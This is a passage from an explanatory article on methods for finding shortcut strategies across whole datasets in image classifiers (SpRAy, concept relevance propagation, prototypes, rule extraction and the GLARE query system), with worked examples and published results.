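An eigenvalue is therefore small if linked heatmaps have nearly the same number, and zero if they have exactly the same number. In the example, one list with eigenvalue zero gives the same number to heatmaps 1 to 3 and zero to the others, and another does the reverse. The six eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so the eigengap comes after the second one and indicates two clusters.

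Groups in real data are rarely completely separate. Suppose heatmap 3 has a relevance of 42 in the corner and 58 elsewhere. Its nearest neighbours are now heatmaps 2 and 4, which adds one link between the groups. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is exactly zero, but the largest jump still comes after the second. The eigenvector for 0.44 is proportional to 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1, so its signs divide the heatmaps into the two groups.

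To find more than two clusters, the analyst uses several eigenvectors. Each heatmap gets one number from each eigenvector, and these numbers are its coordinates in a space called the spectral embedding. A standard algorithm such as k-means then clusters the heatmaps in this space. K-means assigns every point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres.

In a simulation with four groups of random points, Lapuschkin and colleagues found four eigenvalues of exactly zero when the groups did not overlap. With some overlap, the eigengap still indicated four groups, but with heavy overlap there was no clear gap.

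For the PASCAL VOC photographs, they set the number of neighbours to the logarithm of the number of images. They also used a normalised Laplacian, which adjusts for how many links each heatmap has, so they could compare eigenvalues between classes of different sizes. To see the clusters, they plotted the heatmaps as points on a plane using t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar items close together.

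### Why SpRAy clusters heatmaps instead of images

Photographs can resemble each other in ways that a classifier may ignore. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the horse photographs themselves, the clusters reflected the layout and colours of the scenes. A copyright tag covers so few pixels that it hardly affects the distance between two photographs, but it can receive most of the relevance in a heatmap. Two tagged photographs of different scenes can therefore be far apart even though their heatmaps are close together.

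Recordings of Atari games show the same difference. Frames from Breakout formed many small clusters, because the wall changes slowly as bricks disappear. The heatmaps of the same frames formed only two or three clusters. One covered the early game, when the wall was mostly intact, and another covered the end, when the network had dug a tunnel through the wall and sent the ball above it.

Looking for unusual activity inside the network may not be enough either. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) added a small patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Searching for outliers among the network's hidden activations identified the marked pictures barely better than chance. The same search worked perfectly when the team instead put the patch on pictures from other classes and relabelled them "aeroplane".

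Anders and colleagues explain that only the patch connects a relabelled picture of a dog with "aeroplane", while a picture of an aeroplane with the patch also shows an aeroplane. An artefact is therefore harder to notice when it accompanies real evidence. However, they did not run SpRAy on these pictures, so the experiment shows a weakness of this outlier search more than an advantage of heatmaps.

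### Horses and aeroplanes in PASCAL VOC

For "horse", the photographs and the deep network's heatmaps each had their largest gap after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies:

- a horse and its rider
- a copyright tag in portrait-format photographs
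- a copyright tag in landscape-format photographs
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding competitions

The mean heatmap had already highlighted the tag, but SpRAy also separated the tagged photographs from the rest. The analyst can therefore list, count and test them, for example by removing the tag.

The team also used the eigenvalues to decide which classes to inspect. The first eigenvalue is always zero, so they ranked the 20 classes by the second, where a low value suggests nearly separate groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" came first and "boat" second, noticeably ahead of "car" in third. "Horse" had ranked only eighth by outside-inside ratio. For the deep network, "aeroplane" came third, although its outside-inside ratio was the lowest of all 20 classes.

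Comparing the two classifiers' average precision would have directed attention to birds, dogs and sheep instead, where their scores differed most.

For "aeroplane", the eigenvalues from clustering the deep network's heatmaps had several large gaps. One small cluster contained photographs with a clear blue sky whose heatmaps were strongest along the top and bottom edges. The network was using the padding that made the photographs square, a strategy that manual inspection had missed. Clustering the photographs themselves also separated planes in a blue sky from planes on the ground, but that alone would not have shown that the network used the padding.

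To check their interpretation, the team made the photographs square in other ways. On average, every alternative lowered the network's score for "aeroplane". Borders of random noise lowered it most, and sky-blue borders lowered it less than cropping or borders in a random colour. In photographs without an aeroplane, a uniform border of a suitable colour raised the score. The effect was stronger in the roughly 3,800 landscape photographs than in the roughly 900 portrait ones, whose padding is at the sides. The network had apparently learned to associate aeroplanes with smooth, sky-coloured strips at the top and bottom of a photograph.

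### Ranking a thousand ImageNet classes

An analyst can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but hardly those of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. Anders and colleagues therefore gave each class a separability score, which measures how far apart its clusters are in the spectral embedding. They based it on Fisher discriminant analysis, an older statistical technique. If the embedding has only one dimension, the score compares the distances between cluster means with the spread inside the clusters:

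$$\frac{\sum_k (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} (x_i - \mu_k)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of heatmap $i$, $\mu_k$ is the mean of cluster $k$ and $\mu$ is the overall mean. For six heatmaps at positions 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1, the ratio is 5.7 if the first three form one cluster and the last three the other, but only 0.02 if the clusters are heatmaps 1, 3 and 5 and heatmaps 2, 4 and 6. With more dimensions, the analysis finds the directions that best separate the clusters. Anders and colleagues average the score over several clusterings so that the ranking does not depend on a single choice of the number of clusters.

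#### A test with coloured digits

They first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each digit, they made a dataset in which about 20 per cent of that digit's images had a distinctive colour, and trained a network on it. To find out whether the network had learned the colour as a shortcut, they coloured every validation image and measured its accuracy.

Digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9 had high separability scores. For all of these except 1, accuracy on the coloured images fell below 30 per cent, so the network had learned the shortcut. The score for digit 8 was close to zero, even though the network often mistook coloured digits for an 8. Digit 1 had a high score but comparatively little confusion.

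#### What the ranking found

The team applied the method to VGG-16 on ImageNet and inspected 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. A higher score was a good indicator of a suspected artefact among the top 20, but the ranking was no better than chance at identifying suspected artefacts among the random classes and the bottom 20. Some of the lowest-ranked classes still had suspected artefacts.

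The ranking is therefore useful for choosing a first batch of classes to inspect, but it can't show that the others are free of artefacts. The result for the random classes is also a weak point, since a reliable score should sort those too. Anders and colleagues attribute this result to the small number of artefacts in those classes. They also decided what counted as an artefact, based on the class descriptions and their own understanding of the images.

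The inspection turned up several suspicious clusters:

| Class | What the images in the cluster share |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | The same watermark in the bottom-left corner |
| Stole (a shawl) | Mannequins, with high relevance on their heads |
| Carton | A watermark in Chinese characters across the centre and another in Latin letters at the bottom right |
| Laptop | Computer-generated pictures of the same lid from the same angle on a white background |
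| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Swimming trunks | Men's bare upper bodies |

A distinct cluster doesn't show how much an artefact matters. When the team added the garbage truck watermark to every validation image, the network's accuracy changed only slightly.

A person still has to look at the clusters, as the swimming trunks class shows. Anders and colleagues divided the class into 32 clusters and left out one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the separability score. The two that contributed most contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The cluster with the upper bodies came third, so an analyst who checked only the most distinct cluster would have missed it.

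This cluster also stood out only when the team used relevance from inside the network instead of at the pixels. Separability was highest at the pixels for the laptop lids and the grey borders, but at the fourth layer of the network's feature extractor for swimming trunks. Upper bodies differ in position and posture, so pixel heatmaps that highlight them may have little in common.

### Software for the whole workflow

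Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, describe three free programs that together carry out a SpRAy analysis:

- **Zennit** computes heatmaps for networks built with PyTorch, a widely used programming library. It lets users apply a different LRP rule to each part of a network. Captum, a more general PyTorch package, offers only the ε-rule.
- **CoRelAy** carries out the shrinking, embedding and clustering. It stores intermediate results, so an analyst who changes the number of clusters doesn't have to repeat the earlier steps.
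- **ViRelAy** displays the results in a web browser. Each heatmap appears as a point on a plane, and selecting points brings up the images and heatmaps behind them.

The journal article appeared in January 2026, but a 2021 preprint, *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, mentions that researchers had already used the programs to analyse millions of ImageNet images.

ViRelAy's tutorial *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets* uses the Fisher vector classifier to show how much work the analyst still has to do. The k-means clusters for "horse" reveal little, so the tutorial advises looking for small, isolated groups of points in the t-SNE plot. The photographs in one tear-shaped group seem to have little in common until the viewer spots a copyright notice at the bottom of each. The heatmaps, laid over the photographs, show strong positive relevance on the notices and little or even negative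 relevance on the horses.

The tutorial also reports that each of several isolated groups has its own copyright notice, but Lapuschkin and colleagues distinguish the tag clusters by the format of the photographs. Both descriptions may be correct if notices from different photographers tend to come with different formats, but neither source checks whether they do. Someone removing the artefact would need to know, because the two descriptions suggest different ways to search for the remaining tags.

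The tag was already known when the tutorial was written, so the tutorial demonstrates how to display an artefact but does not test whether a newcomer would discover one.

### Using SpRAy to label subgroups

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy on a harder task, labelling which training images contain the artefact. Many methods for correcting a biased network need these labels, which rarely exist. The study compared SpRAy's labels with the correct ones.

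The team trained ResNet-18 networks on five two-class datasets. In each, an accidental feature was associated with one of the classes. For example, most smiling faces had a bold watermark and most other faces a faint one. Four datasets had two versions of 1,000 images each, 500 per class. In the symmetric version, each class contained only 10 exceptions, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark. In the asymmetric version, one class had 10 exceptions and the other was evenly divided. The fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, had a natural imbalance.

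The table shows how many of the images that SpRAy assigned to each group really belonged there.

| Dataset | Accidental feature | Correct in small groups | Correct in large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 100% and 82% | 100% and 99.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 100% | 98% to 99.8% |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | Boldness of a watermark | 20% and 58% | 99% and 99% |
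| Smiling faces, asymmetric | Boldness of a watermark | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Blond hair, both versions | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Breast cancer tissue, symmetric | Colouring by hospital | 73% in one class, none in the other | 99.6% in one class, none in the other |
| Breast cancer tissue, asymmetric | Colouring by hospital | 82% | 65% to 99.8% |
| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 76% and 63% | 87% and 97% |

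Only five of the nine versions had usable labels for all groups. Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the team knew which feature it was looking for and often needed many attempts with different settings. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without this knowledge could repeat the results.

#### Why the small groups were hard to find

Overall accuracy would hide SpRAy's errors on the small groups. In the symmetric version of the smiling faces, SpRAy put 30 images from one class into a group that should have had 10, and only 6 of them belonged there. In the other class, it put 12 images into the small group, and 7 of them belonged there. It still labelled about 964 of the 1,000 images correctly. Assigning every image to the large group of its class would have found none of the exceptions but labelled 980 images correctly.

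Delzer and Bender suggest that a handful of exceptions may differ too much from each other to form a recognisable pattern. Clusters can also follow another feature that stands out more. In the tissue dataset, some pictures from one hospital had a black bar across them, and the clusters followed the bar instead of the colouring. For blond hair, the clusters often followed the background colour instead of the person's gender.

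Small groups can't explain all the errors. In the asymmetric tissue dataset, 9 of the 10 exceptions ended up in the right group. In the other class, which had 250 images from each hospital, only about 67 per cent of the labels were correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The colour difference between the hospitals is often subtle, so the heatmaps may not have differed enough to separate the two.

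The complexity of the feature mattered too. A network can recognise gender from a beard, a hairstyle, make-up or the shape of the chin, so the heatmaps of men need not resemble each other. The watermark was a simple feature, but it appeared in every picture and varied continuously from invisible to solid. The team called it bold above a value of 0.5 and faint below, so pictures with values of 0.49 and 0.51 had different labels although their watermarks looked almost the same. This is a harder test than the horse photographs, which either have a copyright tag or don't.

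#### Finding a strategy or labelling every image

SpRAy can still serve its original purpose when the labels are poor, because an analyst can discover an artefact from a cluster that contains only some of the affected images. The clusters based on background colour may even show a real shortcut, since Delzer and Bender suspect that the background happened to correlate with hair colour in their small sample. They had no labels for the background and did not investigate further.

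Labelling errors matter more when the labels are used to correct a network. On the follicle images, one method that makes the network less sensitive to an unwanted feature raised average accuracy across the four groups from 72.5 to 79.8 per cent with the correct labels, but lowered it to 68.8 per cent with SpRAy's labels. Another method reached 78.3 per cent with SpRAy's labels and 76.6 per cent with the correct ones. The test set had only about 150 images, so small differences may be due to chance.

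### What the clusters depend on

#### Resolution and layer

Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained similar results on PASCAL VOC with grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10, 20 by 20 and 50 by 50 cells, which suggests that grid size matters little for large or strongly marked features such as tags and borders. A coarse grid reduces the effect of small shifts, but features that share a cell can't be told apart. Adding up the colour channels can also remove useful information, so Anders and colleagues kept them separate when looking for the coloured digits.

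In Delzer and Bender's experiments, the layer they took the relevance from affected the labels more than any other setting. For the squares, a middle layer separated bright from dark backgrounds better than the second-to-last layer. Most of the other datasets worked best with relevance from layers close to the output. Heatmaps that looked clear to a person did not necessarily give better clusters.

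#### Alignment

SpRAy on pixel heatmaps compares where the relevance is, not the image content there, so the same strategy can appear as several clusters. For example, reliance on copyright tags split into separate clusters for portrait and landscape photographs. In Video Pinball, another Atari game, a network scored points by moving the ball repeatedly through the same part of the table, and the heatmaps formed one cluster for a high ball and another for a low one.

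A tag that always appears in one of the four corners may form four clusters, and a tag that can appear anywhere may form none. Different objects in the same place can also end up in one cluster. Clustering by visual concept instead of location reduces these problems.

#### The number of neighbours and clusters

The eigengap for the six heatmaps in the worked example depends on how many neighbours each heatmap links to. In the original version, with two neighbours each, the eigenvalues were 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. With three neighbours, every heatmap has to link to at least one from the other group, because its own group has only two others. The eigenvalues become 0, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 6, and the eigengap disappears although the heatmaps are the same.

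A group can be separate only if it has more members than each heatmap has neighbours. For a class of 500 images, the natural logarithm of the class size gives about six neighbours, so a group of five tagged images will always have links to untagged ones. Ten images could form a separate group, but only if the six nearest neighbours of each are among the other nine. Weakening the links with distance reduces this problem. On PASCAL VOC, Lapuschkin and colleagues found little difference between weighted and unweighted links, but their tagged group was much larger.

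Even with good links, a clustering algorithm may divide the points badly. Delzer and Bender tried four, and three almost never produced usable labels. The fourth, DBSCAN, which looks for dense areas, occasionally did. They suspect that extreme differences in group size caused the poor results. Drawing the boundaries by hand in ViRelAy was far more reliable.

#### The analyst's reading

When analysts draw cluster boundaries by hand, the result depends on the plot. Delzer and Bender compared t-SNE with UMAP, another algorithm that plots similar items close together. UMAP separated the groups more sharply but often broke the largest one into pieces, which an analyst could mistake for additional strategies. t-SNE often merged the groups into a continuous band. They found it most reliable to look at several plots made with different settings. This also gives an analyst more chances to find a grouping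 that confirms a suspicion, so it helps to check a promising cluster on images that weren't used to find it.

A lack of clusters is also easy to misread. If a classifier relied on the same artefact in every image, its heatmaps would form one even cloud with no clearly separate groups. If that artefact were always in the same place, the mean heatmap would reveal it more easily than SpRAy. ViRelAy's tutorial contrasts the horses with the birds, whose heatmaps form an even cloud, and takes this as a sign of a robust and coherent strategy. But the Fisher vector classifier's average precision for birds was only 45.90, and its outside-inside ratio for them was the third highest of the 20 classes.

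## Grouping relevance by visual concept instead of location

Region sums, mean heatmaps and clusters of pixel heatmaps show where the evidence lies, but not what the classifier recognised there. This causes two opposite errors. If a classifier recognises cars by their wheels, a wheel on the left and a wheel on the right give different heatmaps, so SpRAy may put the two photographs in separate clusters. If a classifier recognises some cats by fur colour and others by fur texture, their heatmaps may look the same, because colour and texture occupy the same pixels. Delzer and Bender note that the second problem is worst for features that cover large areas, such as background textures and colour casts.

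Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues give an example in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. A network estimated the ages of three people from photographs of their faces, and all three heatmaps highlighted the eyes. The network relied on large irises and round eyes for the age group 3–7, more visible eye whites and eyebrows for 25–32, and wrinkles for 60+. The eye region could have the same share of relevance in all three photographs, even though the network used different features in each.

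### From one hidden channel to one number

A convolutional layer applies a set of filters to its input. Each filter responds to one pattern wherever it occurs, and its outputs at all positions form a channel. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, treats each channel as a visual concept, such as fur or a red spot, and measures how much evidence passes through it:

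1. Run LRP from the chosen class score back to a hidden layer.
2. Keep the relevance of one channel in that layer and set the relevance of all the others to zero.
3. Continue the backward pass to the pixels. The result is a heatmap for that channel alone.
4. Add up this heatmap to get a single number.
5. Repeat for the other channels and list the numbers. This list, or vector, describes the image.

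The only change to the LRP rule is an extra factor at the chosen layer:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, \delta_{kc} \, R_k$$

Here $\delta_{kc}$ is 1 if neuron $k$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. In the two-pixel network from the first section, the hidden neurons A and B can serve as two channels. The heatmap for A gives the pixels −4 and −1, and the heatmap for B gives them +8 and −1. Summing each heatmap gives the vector (−5, +7) for this image, and its entries add up to the score of 2.

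If no relevance is lost between the hidden layer and the pixels, a channel's heatmap sums to the relevance the channel had in the hidden layer. An analyst who only needs the vector of channel totals can therefore stop the backward pass at the hidden layer and sum each channel's relevance there. This single pass gives the totals for all channels, such as the 512 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16.

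Summing a channel's relevance over all positions removes the information about location. Suppose a classifier labels three photographs "car", each with a total relevance of 10. The first shows a wheel on the left, the second a wheel on the right, and the third a watermark on the left.

| | Left half | Right half | Wheel channel | Window channel | Lettering channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
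| Photograph 2 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Photograph 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Photographs 1 and 3 are identical when compared by location, and photograph 2 is 8.5 from both. Photographs 1 and 2 are 1.4 apart when compared by channel, while photograph 3 is 8.5 from the first and 9.3 from the second. Clustering the channel vectors would therefore group the two wheels (photographs 1 and 2) and separate the watermark (photograph 3).

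In PASCAL VOC, SpRAy split the copyright tags into portrait and landscape clusters. In a convolutional network, a channel that responds to lettering might group them together. The Fisher vector classifier that used the tags has no convolutional channels, so an analyst would have to use some other unit, such as groups of Fisher vector dimensions.

#### Bringing location back

Position sometimes matters, for instance when an analyst wants to know whether a channel responds to the object or its surroundings. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, extended CRP to networks that locate objects in an image. For each channel, they computed the share of its positive relevance that fell outside the object and averaged this share over many images. When they altered the backgrounds with noise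 or plain colours, the relevance of channels with a higher share generally changed more, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.80 across four networks.

In one of these networks, channels that respond to dogs helped it detect frisbees. When the team edited the dog out of a photograph, the network no longer detected the frisbee. The average effect was much smaller. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6 per cent in photographs with a dog and had no significant effect in photographs without one.

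### Working out what a channel responds to

A channel has only a number, so a person has to name it. Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which the channel had the highest relevance and crop them to the part that the channel's heatmap highlights. The older approach collects the images with the highest activation, which can include images where the pattern was present but did not affect the decision.

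Four channels of a VGG-16 network show how activation and relevance differ. All four respond to buttons or keys, so their activations are similar for a laptop and a remote control. But for "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance for either class and mattered mainly for typewriter keyboards. Activation vectors would therefore miss much of what separates the two classes.

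Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that names such as "red spot" or "black eyes" are one person's interpretation of a few images. A name may also be wrong for some classes. Channel 361 in a late layer of one VGG-16 network responded to watermarks on pictures of safes, whistles, mops and can openers, but also to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs. Removing the channel would suppress an artefact in some classes and useful evidence in others. In one of the networks that Dreyer and colleagues studied for context bias, one channel responded to waves around boats, blankets on beds and the feathers of birds. A name based on one class therefore needs to be checked again for each new class.

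Conversely, one concept can be spread over several channels. The watermark on one picture of a safe passed through at least six, so an analyst who looked at them one at a time could underestimate its total contribution. There are also many channels to look at. Even with the LRP rule that concentrated relevance the most, Dreyer and colleagues needed between 18 and 42 per cent of the channels, depending on the network, to account for 80 per cent of the relevance.

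Achtibat and colleagues tested whether the extra information helps people. They trained one network to use a black border around the image and another that did not use it. For each explanation method, 25 participants recruited online judged from the explanations whether the border had affected a prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
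| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in both columns. Participants did best with the CRP explanations but found them the least clear. They knew which artefact to look for, so the study doesn't show that CRP would help people discover an unknown one.

### Prototypes for each class

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, use channel vectors to summarise whole classes. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), computes the vector $\nu$ of every training image in a class and fits a Gaussian mixture model to the vectors. This model describes the data as several overlapping clouds of points:

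$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \mathcal{N}(\nu; \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ is the fraction of the class that belongs to cloud $i$, $\mu_i$ is the cloud's centre, and $\Sigma_i$ describes its spread and which channels tend to rise and fall together. Each centre is a prototype and ideally represents one strategy. The method illustrates each prototype with the training image closest to it.

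Unlike a plain clustering, the model can also assess new images. A low $p(\nu)$ means the network reached its decision in an unusual way, and the difference $\nu - \mu_i$ shows which channels were responsible. In one flamingo photograph, the water channel had more relevance than in the prototype and the red channel had less.

#### What the prototypes revealed

On ImageNet, the prototypes exposed several kinds of problem:

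- **Wrong labels:** tigers in the class "tiger cat", buses in "passenger car" and lacewing butterflies in "lacewing", which is a different insect.
- **Accompanying objects:** dogs with tennis balls, and white wolves or lynxes behind fences.
- **Poor image quality:** so many blurred pictures in classes such as "milk can" and "Windsor tie" that the network used blur as evidence.

For "carton", the most characteristic channel of the prototype responded to the Chinese watermark that Anders and colleagues had found with SpRAy. The class also contained a group of images far from the prototype that showed cats sitting in cartons, and the network used the cats as evidence for "carton". When Dreyer and colleagues allowed more prototypes, one of them represented the cat images. An artefact can be part of a class's most typical pattern or appear only among the outliers, so an analyst has to inspect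 both.

#### How well the prototypes work

Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on 20 ImageNet classes with three networks. They had no correct list of strategies within a class, so they used related classes as a substitute. They fitted eight prototypes to eight similar animal classes, such as cats, and checked how often the model assigned a new image to the right one. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The table gives the range across the three networks for relevance vectors (LRP with the ε-rule) and for vectors of each channel's highest activation.

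| Test | Relevance | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| New images assigned to the right prototype | 56% to 71% | 28% to 40% |
| Detection of images from other classes (50% is chance) | 71% to 83% | 54% to 58% |
| Similarity of prototypes fitted to different subsets | 91% to 96% | 99% |
| Concentration on a few channels | 37% | 5% to 10% |

Relevance did much better on the first two tests, but these may favour it. If the backward pass starts from each image's own class, the relevance vector already contains information about that class, while activations don't depend on the chosen class. The activation prototypes were more stable, but this counts for less because their vectors spread almost evenly over all channels and so are bound to resemble each other.

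In another test, the team switched off the channels that were most important in the nearest prototype, measuring importance by either relevance or activation. The class score fell slightly more with relevance in all three networks, which suggests that the channels chosen by relevance were more important.

The same model can flag images that don't belong to any class the network knows. For networks trained on bird species, PCX separated birds from unrelated pictures with an average score of 98.0, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. The best of three established methods scored 92.0. For networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, one of those methods was slightly better than PCX. In one failure, a blurred picture of a scene passed as a typical "Windsor tie" because of the blur channel, which is how the team traced the network's use of blur in that class.

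The analyst must still choose the number of prototypes. Using more prototypes improved the assignment of new images but made the prototypes less stable. Estimates of a cloud's spread also become unreliable for small classes. With 512 channels, a full description of one cloud's spread has 131,328 separate values, while an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images.

### Rules about named objects

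Some methods describe the evidence using objects that people have already labelled, rather than unnamed channels. An early example, *POEM* (Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava, 2022), looks for patterns such as "if bed then bedroom" in the image regions that a network relies on. Other systems start from the network's own units. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) turns neurons in the last layer into logical conditions and uses causal tests to link them to visual concepts. *NEUROLOGIC* also extracts logical rules directly from deep networks.

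Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, use photographs whose objects people have outlined and named. For each photograph, they look for small sets of objects that are enough for the classifier's decision. They blur everything outside a set, and the set is sufficient if the class score stays at or above 95 per cent of its original value. It is minimal if no smaller set within it is sufficient. Since trying every combination would take too long, the search adds one object at a time and continues with the three most promising sets. A photograph can have several minimal sets.

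To summarise a class, the method first picks the set that explains the most photographs, then the one that explains the most of those remaining, and so on. For "bedroom", the most common sets were:

| Objects that were enough together | Bedroom photographs |
|---|---|
| Bed | 26% |
| Wall and bed | 25% |
| Wall and background | 7% |
| Wall and sofa | 5% |
| Wall | 4% |
| Wall, floor and bed | 3% |

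In ordinary logic, "bed" would make "wall and bed" redundant. Here both are needed because the bed alone was not enough in the second group of photographs. The percentages are shares of photographs, not amounts of relevance, so they can't show whether the bed or the wall supplied more of the evidence.

For the classes "street" and "bedroom", about 20 such sets covered roughly 85 per cent of the decisions on new photographs. Vasu and colleagues also built one ordered list of rules for all classes. On photographs of scenes, the list's prediction matched the classifier's in 74 per cent of cases for VGG-19 and 76 per cent for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. With parts of objects instead of whole objects, the figures were 50 and 53 per cent.

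The paper takes the 76 per cent to mean that the rules capture about 85 per cent of the transformer's behaviour, because the classifier is only about 90 per cent accurate. That adjustment is hard to justify if the 76 per cent already measures agreement with the classifier's decisions, including the wrong ones. In that case, the rules fail to reproduce about a quarter of the decisions.

### Questions in ordinary language

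A complete set of rules can be too long to read, and most users want to know something specific. Vasu and Mangannavar (2026), in *GLARE*, therefore store the explanations of individual photographs in a database that users can question in ordinary language. The system, which appeared in June 2026, works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the question into SQL, a standard language for database queries.
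2. The system checks the query and runs it on the stored explanations.
3. A second language model puts the result into words.
4. The system displays example photographs with the important objects highlighted.

The first language model has no access to the classifier. It only translates questions into database queries, so the figures in the answer come from the database. Vasu and Mangannavar trained it on 50,000 artificial question-query pairs that they generated from 24 templates. The templates cover questions such as how often an object appears in the explanations for a class, or which objects distinguish two classes.

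In the paper's example, a user asks GLARE which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms. The answer is that sculptures "most often appear with walls (80% of the time)", followed by sofas at 60 per cent. These percentages come from only 15 cases. The database records which objects mattered to the classifier, so the answer means that the wall was part of the evidence in 12 of them. The wording is easy to misread as a description of living rooms, nearly all of which have walls.

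The evaluation compared the results of GLARE's queries with those of correct ones:

| Questions | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Same types as in training | 95.2% |
| Same types, with spelling errors | 79.6% |
| Same types, with words missing | 42.6% |
| Unfamiliar wording | 45.1% |
| Unfamiliar types of query | 19.5% |
| Database for Pascal VOC, with different objects | 89.6% |

The language model clearly outperformed a simple program that matched fixed phrases, which reached 74.4 per cent on the first set. The model also performed well with new object names, but much worse on the 300 questions with unfamiliar wording or query types. Only 35.0 per cent of those results were correct, although 99.3 per cent of the queries ran without an error.

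Vasu and Mangannavar regard this as graceful degradation, because the model falls back on the closest known query. It is a risk for someone auditing a classifier, because the system may answer a different question from the one the user asked without warning. Showing the query in plain words next to the answer would help. The tests used artificial questions and measured only the translation, so it is still unknown whether GLARE helps people understand a classifier better.

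### Evidence without a name

A system based on named objects can report only evidence that someone has named. *AtomEx* (2026) shows that the evidence for a class can be something other than the obvious object. It explains a vision transformer using a simpler model that imitates it, and marks the image regions that support a class. In two images of the class "paddle" with no visible paddle, it marked regions on people's caps and along the boat. Annotations that listed only "person" and "boat" would point to the right area but would not show that the caps mattered.

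The copyright tag in the horse photographs would be harder still to find. It is not one of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, so a database built on those names would usually count it as background. One of the bedroom rules already has this problem. "Wall and background" was enough for 7 per cent of the photographs, but the rule doesn't show what in the background mattered. For horses, GLARE could at best show that many decisions depended on the background, and the user would have to spot the tag in the example photographs.

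## Testing whether a summary is true of the classifier

A mean heatmap can be clean, stable and wrong, because averaging removes random errors but keeps systematic ones. The relevance of pixel $p$ in image $n$ can be written as

$$R_p^{(n)} = c_p^{(n)} + b_p + e_p^{(n)}$$

Here $c_p^{(n)}$ is the pixel's true contribution, $b_p$ is an error the attribution method makes at this position in every image, and $e_p^{(n)}$ is random noise. Averaging over $N$ images shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$ but does not change $b_p$.

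Suppose a classifier ignores a corner of the image, but the attribution method always adds 0.3 there, with noise of standard deviation 2. With 25 images, the 95 per cent interval for the mean runs from about −0.48 to 1.08 and includes zero. With 10,000 images it runs from about 0.26 to 0.34, so it seems certain, wrongly, that the corner matters. Resampling the images doesn't help, because every resampled mean contains the same error. Errors in the attribution method can also mislead clustering. If the method reacts to any lettering, photographs with a text tag may form a cluster even when the classifier ignores the tag.

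Checking a summary requires evidence from outside the heatmaps. The strongest tests change the images and record how the classifier being explained responds. Weaker tests check the attribution method on other classifiers, where the evidence behind their decisions is already known. The weakest tests check only that the heatmaps depend on what the network has learned.

### Removing and inserting the copyright tag

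Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the copyright tag from a photograph in which the Fisher vector classifier had recognised a horse. Without the tag, the classifier no longer found a horse. The strong relevance in the corner disappeared, and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The deep network still recognised the horse, with almost the same score and heatmap as before.

They also tried the reverse, pasting the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it labelled the edited one "horse". Their figure for this edit covers only that classifier.

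Removing the tag shows that the classifier needed it to label the first picture a horse, and inserting it shows that it was enough to produce that label in the second. An analyst should try both, because removal alone can miss a tag that the classifier uses but doesn't need. The meadow may have helped, though, since horses often stand on grass, and the same tag might not make the classifier label a car in a garage as a horse. The team also chose the pictures, so these edits don't show how many of the tagged photographs would lose their label.

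### From single edits to a dataset-wide effect

To measure the effect on a dataset, the analyst makes the same edit in every tagged photograph and compares it with an edit that should not matter. If $\Delta_n(M)$ is the drop in score from replacing region $M$ in image $n$, and $M'$ is a control region, the average effect is

$$E = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ \Delta_n(M) - \Delta_n(M') \right]$$

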